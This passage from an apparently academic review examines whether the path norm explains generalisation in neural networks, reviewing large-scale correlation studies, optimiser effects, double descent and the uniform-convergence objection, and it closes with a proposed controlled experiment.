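In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extended path norms and their bounds to networks with biases, skip connections (which only add paths) and max pooling. This let them evaluate the sharpest known path-norm bounds on ResNets, a widely used family of deep convolutional networks, with the ImageNet photograph collection.

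### Bounds and their size

Bounds for large networks rarely meet the first standard. Jiang and colleagues state that almost all existing bounds are vacuous on current deep learning tasks. Even with 50,000 inputs of length 1, the earlier two-layer bound is below 1 only if the path norm is below about 53. Lei and Xie obtained bounds below 1 on two easy image tasks, but only by measuring how far the input weights moved from their starting values.

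A common reply is that these bounds can depend on the right quantities even if their constants are too pessimistic. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this as a reason to compare rankings instead of values. If the path norm is the right quantity, networks with a larger norm should have a larger generalisation gap, whatever the constants are.

### Early comparisons

A simple check is to train a network on random labels. A large network can fit them perfectly, but its test error is then no better than chance, so a good complexity measure should be much larger for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Neyshabur ran this comparison on a deep convolutional network. Other experiments compared networks of increasing size, and solutions that fitted the training data equally well but generalised differently.

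In *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018) cite this work as evidence that the path norm tracks generalisation error more accurately than other norms. They extended it to networks of several widths and depths with different shares of random labels. The path-norm bound followed the measured gap well in small networks, but the fit got worse as width and depth increased.

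They attribute this to dependence between paths. A network with three inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs has six paths, but four of them determine the other two. For example, the path from input 2 to output 2 equals the product of the paths 1→2 and 2→1, divided by the path 1→1. The path norm counts all six as if they were independent. Zheng and colleagues propose a norm that uses only an independent set of paths, and the bound based on it followed the generalisation gap at every size they tried.

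Comparing networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels is an easy test to pass, because the two kinds differ so much. Jiang and colleagues warn that random labels change the data artificially and that conclusions drawn from them may not apply to ordinary training.

### The 2019 comparison of 40 measures

Jiang and colleagues trained 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings. They stopped each run at the same training loss, because otherwise differences in the loss would predict the generalisation gap. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks, on which they tested over 40 complexity measures.

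They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation τ, which compares networks two at a time. It is 1 if the measure always orders them correctly, −1 if it never does, and 0 if its ordering is no better than chance. The share of pairs ordered correctly is (1 + τ)/2. Over all pairs, the path norm scored 0.373, or 69 percent correct. The number of weights scored −0.175, and a bound based on the largest singular value of each layer scored −0.537, so larger values of these two measures usually went with smaller generalisation gaps.

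A high overall score can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that depends only on depth and is otherwise random would score 0.362, almost as much as the path norm. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results. The table compares the path norm with their best measure of sharpness, which is how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss.

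| Setting that varies | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.934 | 0.824 |
| Weight decay | 0.338 | 0.741 |
| Dropout | 0.270 | 0.148 |
| Batch size | 0.252 | 0.570 |
| Width | 0.178 | 0.269 |
| Optimiser | 0.153 | 0.297 |
| Learning rate | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.516 |

A measure based only on depth would average 0.11, so the path norm reflects more than depth. But when depth is left out, the path norm's average falls from 0.311 to 0.21, which corresponds to putting about 60 percent of pairs in the right order. For the learning rate, it is close to guessing. For comparison, a measure equal to the true generalisation gap plus a random error of 2 percentage points would score 0.487, and one with an error of 5 points would score 0.256.

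Correlation also doesn't show that the norm causes the gap, because a setting such as the learning rate might lower each separately. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by measuring how much the norm helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap once we know some of their settings. The path norm removed 10 to 13 percent of the remaining uncertainty when the known setting was anything except depth, and 3 percent when it was depth.

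According to the theory, dividing the path norm by the margin should help, but it barely changed the overall score and turned the correlation for dropout from positive to negative.

### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction, because averages hide failures. They varied learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, and used ten random seeds for each of 1,000 combinations. They compared pairs of combinations that differed in one setting, leaving out pairs whose generalisation gaps were too close to tell apart with 10,000 test images.

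All 24 measures they tested failed by this standard, because each predicted the wrong direction for every combination of seeds under at least one change of setting. The path norm still did well on average, as in the earlier study, and came close to being reliable on SVHN alone. It was also among the best measures at predicting the size of the gap after one linear rescaling shared by all the networks.

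The 2014 experiment that first suggested a norm-based explanation varied network width, but this study provides little evidence about width. The generalisation gap changed so little with width that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons were usable. The networks were already very wide for their data.

A bound of the form √(C/n) can also rise as the training set size n grows, because C depends on the trained weights and may grow faster than n. C did grow faster than n for some norm-based measures in small networks. Dziugaite and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Nagarajan and Kolter that some of the best available bounds increased with training set size while the error fell.

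### Sharpness and norm together

Cheng and colleagues test whether a norm predicts the generalisation gap better when combined with sharpness. They compare pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and a lower norm, and count how often that network fails to have the smaller gap. Guessing would fail 50 percent of the time. They measure sharpness separately for tiny changes to the weights and for changes of about half each weight's size. The table gives the failure rates in percent for the path norm, adjusted for depth, and for a norm of the network's outputs on a reference dataset. All the networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent.

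| Networks | Path norm, tiny changes | Path norm, large changes | Output norm, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 15.1 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| ResNet18 without normalisation | 61.0 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 without normalisation | 66.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet without normalisation | 56.9 | 41.9 | 31.3 |
| Four architectures pooled | 70.1 | 36.8 | 2.1 |

The path norm tracks the generalisation gap well within some architectures but poorly across them. Sharpness may explain even the good results better than the norm does. In a linear fit on both measures for VGG13 without normalisation, the path norm has a negative coefficient, so at equal sharpness a larger norm went with a smaller gap.

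The output norm is more consistent, but part of its success may come from measuring the gap in loss rather than error rate. Losses such as cross-entropy penalise confident mistakes more than less confident ones, so networks with larger outputs can have a larger gap even if they make the same number of mistakes.

### Changing the optimiser

The most damaging results come from Zhang and Louis (2025), whose paper *Position* argues that many measures of generalisation are fragile. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. When they changed only the optimiser or its learning rate, the curve of test error against training set size stayed much the same.

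| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | Change as training data increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | About 10⁵ at first | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | About 10⁻¹ | Changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ at first | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences. The norm also kept changing after the networks reached 100 percent training accuracy, falling with SGD and rising with Adam at the higher learning rate. In a separate test with 10,000 images, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed whether the norm rose or fell as more labels were corrupted. The path norm therefore fails the third standard in these networks, because whether it increases with the difficulty of the data depends on the learning rate.

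A small norm cannot be why the SGD-trained network generalises, because its norm is large and its test error is still low. This does not contradict the path-norm bound, which only gives a guarantee when the norm is small. If networks with norms of 10⁵ and 10⁻¹ predict equally well, something else they share probably explains why they generalise.

Zhang and Louis suggest a reason based on linear regression. Suppose training picks the exact fit with the smallest ℓ_p norm, for p between 1 and 2, and we measure a different norm, ℓ_r. As the training set grows, the measured norm keeps changing if r < 2(p − 1) and levels off if r > 2(p − 1). With r = 1, it keeps changing for p = 2 but levels off for p = 1.2. How a norm behaves therefore depends on which norm training minimises. Adam and SGD may also favour different solutions in a deep network, and path-norm theory describes only the solutions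 that minimise the path norm.

Optimisers affect what a network learns, so Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should react to the optimiser when the predictions change. They object to large changes in a measure when test error and predictions stay nearly the same. Two networks with similar test errors may still compute different functions, so Zhang and Louis recommend comparing networks at matched points, such as when each first reaches 100 percent training accuracy.

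As an alternative, they use a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. The bound tracked both the amount and the difficulty of the data, and it was not vacuous. But it ignores the optimiser, and their way of computing it treats the network as infinitely wide, so it cannot reflect any benefit from learning new directions.

### Double descent against the norm

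As a model gets larger, its test error often falls, rises to a peak around the size where it can just fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how test error varies with a norm instead of model size.

The size of the output weights can be calculated for networks with random, frozen input weights whose output weights are the shortest vector that fits the data. When the width m exceeds the number of training examples n, the expected squared length of the output weights is approximately proportional to m/(m − n). This factor is 11 at m = 1.1n, 2 at m = 2n and 1.11 at m = 10n. Just above m = n, the network has barely enough freedom to fit the noise, so its output weights have to be very large. Extra neurons allow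 a fit with smaller weights.

Test error in this range is a constant plus a multiple of the squared norm, so it falls with width as the norm does. The second descent is therefore a return to smaller norms, which supports the idea that norm matters more than network size. But a network below the threshold and one above it can have the same norm, and the larger one then has lower test error, so the norm alone does not determine the error even in this model. The model also corresponds to Bach's kernel space F₂ rather than to the path norm, because its input weights are not trained.

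Wang and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer ReLU networks with biases on 4,000 MNIST images, with 10, 20 or 30 percent of the labels corrupted. They varied the width, repeated each experiment ten times and compared four norms. The sum of squared weights and a measure based on singular values kept rising with width, so plotting test loss against them still showed double descent. The distance from the starting weights levelled off and eventually seemed to rise again. Only the path norm rose until the threshold and then fell with the test loss. Wang and colleagues judged it the most suitable of the four.

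This evidence is the most closely related to the two-layer theory, but the definition of the norm weakens it. The study used the sum of squared paths, φ_2², without the square root. For m equal neurons with a fixed Euclidean path norm Σ_j ‖w_j‖‖v_j‖ = B, φ_2² equals B²/m, so going from 100 to 1,000 neurons cuts it to a tenth without changing the function. Some of the observed fall may come from this effect. Measuring the Euclidean path norm in the same networks would show how much.

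### The uniform-convergence objection

All the path-norm bounds we derived hold for every network in a class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, prove that such bounds fail for some overparameterised linear classifiers and neural networks trained by gradient descent. They shrink the class as far as possible, keeping only classifiers that gradient descent produces and whose test error is below a small ε. Even then, the best uniform bound is above 1 − ε.

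A small linear example shows how this can happen. Each of 100 training examples has a label y of +1 or −1 and one useful input equal to 0.07y. The other 10,000 inputs are noise, scaled so that the noise vector has length about 1. One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to Σ_i y_i x_i. If the weights equal this sum, the useful input contributes about 0.5 to y f(x) on a new example. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, so almost every prediction is correct.

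If we reverse the noise vector in every training example, the resulting set is exactly as probable as the original. But the classifier learned from the original noise, so on each reversed example the noise contributes about −1, the total is about −0.5, and the classifier gets all 100 wrong. A uniform bound must hold for this classifier on nearly every typical sample, including the reversed one, where its error rate is 1 although its true error rate is almost 0. The bound therefore has to be close to 1.

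One reply is that, in the example, the error is higher on the reversed sample than on new data, which is the harmless direction. The argument might therefore not apply to a bound that only limits how far test error can exceed training error. It still applies to the Rademacher bounds, because random signs are symmetric between the two directions.

Weight decay might also change the outcome. In the later thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan states that the results do not rule out uniform convergence for gradient descent with explicit regularisation. Uniform convergence could therefore still explain generalisation in penalised two-layer networks, but adding a penalty does not guarantee this. In the linear example with squared loss, a squared penalty shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction, so the classifier still misclassifies the reversed examples.

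Another reply is that, by a classical theorem for classification, a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) answers that learnability concerns every possible data distribution, whereas here we want to explain one algorithm on one distribution. Uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still be useless for explaining how that algorithm generalises.

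The objection also does not apply to every problem, since Lei and Xie's bound is uniform and was not vacuous. Whether uniform convergence can explain generalisation therefore has to be checked for each task. It appears that no single bound can be tight everywhere in overparameterised settings. Zhang and Louis cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) as showing this.

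### How much the deep-network failures count

The two-layer theory describes networks that minimise the loss plus the Euclidean path norm, but few of the networks in these studies do. Dziugaite and colleagues trained without weight decay. With Adam, the effective penalty differs from weight to weight. In deeper networks, even exactly minimising the weight decay objective does not minimise a path norm.

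Normalisation layers add a further complication because they rescale each neuron's input to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant doesn't change the output. Zhang and Louis prove that, in networks whose output does not depend on the scale of the weights, training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably changing weight decay. The weights and a path norm computed from them can become vastly larger in the second case.

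This depends partly on how we measure the path norm. Dziugaite and colleagues first merge each normalisation layer into the weights before it. If we rescale those weights, the layer divides by the scale of its input, so the extra factor cancels and the merged path norm stays the same. A plain two-layer ReLU network does not have this problem, because its path norm does not change when we rescale a neuron.

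Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor fit in large networks to dependence between paths. This dependence is also absent in the simplest case, a two-layer network with one output. With d inputs and m neurons, the network has dm paths and dm + m weights. Rescaling removes one degree of freedom per neuron, which leaves dm, as many as there are paths, so no path is redundant.

For these reasons, the failures do not refute the two-layer theory, but they count against using it to explain deep networks, which is what made the path norm interesting to many researchers. They also weaken the idea that ordinary training generalises because it keeps the path norm small.

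### A controlled test

A direct test would use plain two-layer ReLU networks with penalised biases and no normalisation, on a dataset small enough that we can list every activation pattern and check the dual constraint exactly. We could train with several optimisers and keep only the runs whose objective is within, say, 1 percent of the dual lower bound, so that we don't mistake a failure to reach the minimum for a failure of the theory. We would record Σ_j |v_j|√(‖w_j‖² + b_j²) rather than φ_2, which can change with width even when the network computes the same function.

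Adding neurons beyond the critical width cannot lower the optimal objective. If test error keeps falling past that width among runs that pass the dual check, the size of the penalised norm cannot be the reason. The optimiser might instead be reaching different solutions with the same objective value.

The next step is to vary the norm while keeping the data and training loss fixed. We could train networks to have two, five and ten times the smallest possible path norm. Neurons that cancel each other would raise the measured norm without affecting the function, so we should merge neurons with the same direction and offset before measuring. Networks can reach a given norm in many ways, so we would need to sample several. Repeating the experiment with more data and with different shares of random labels would test whether the norm tracks the generalisation gap.

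To test whether this particular norm matters, we could train a comparison group with a different penalty, such as a squared penalty on the output weights with frozen input weights, and match it to the first group on both training loss and path norm. If the path norm explains generalisation, test error should rise with the norm at equal training loss, and matched networks should have similar test error however we trained them. If test error still differs consistently between matched networks depending on the optimiser or the type of penalty, the path norm is at best part of the explanation.
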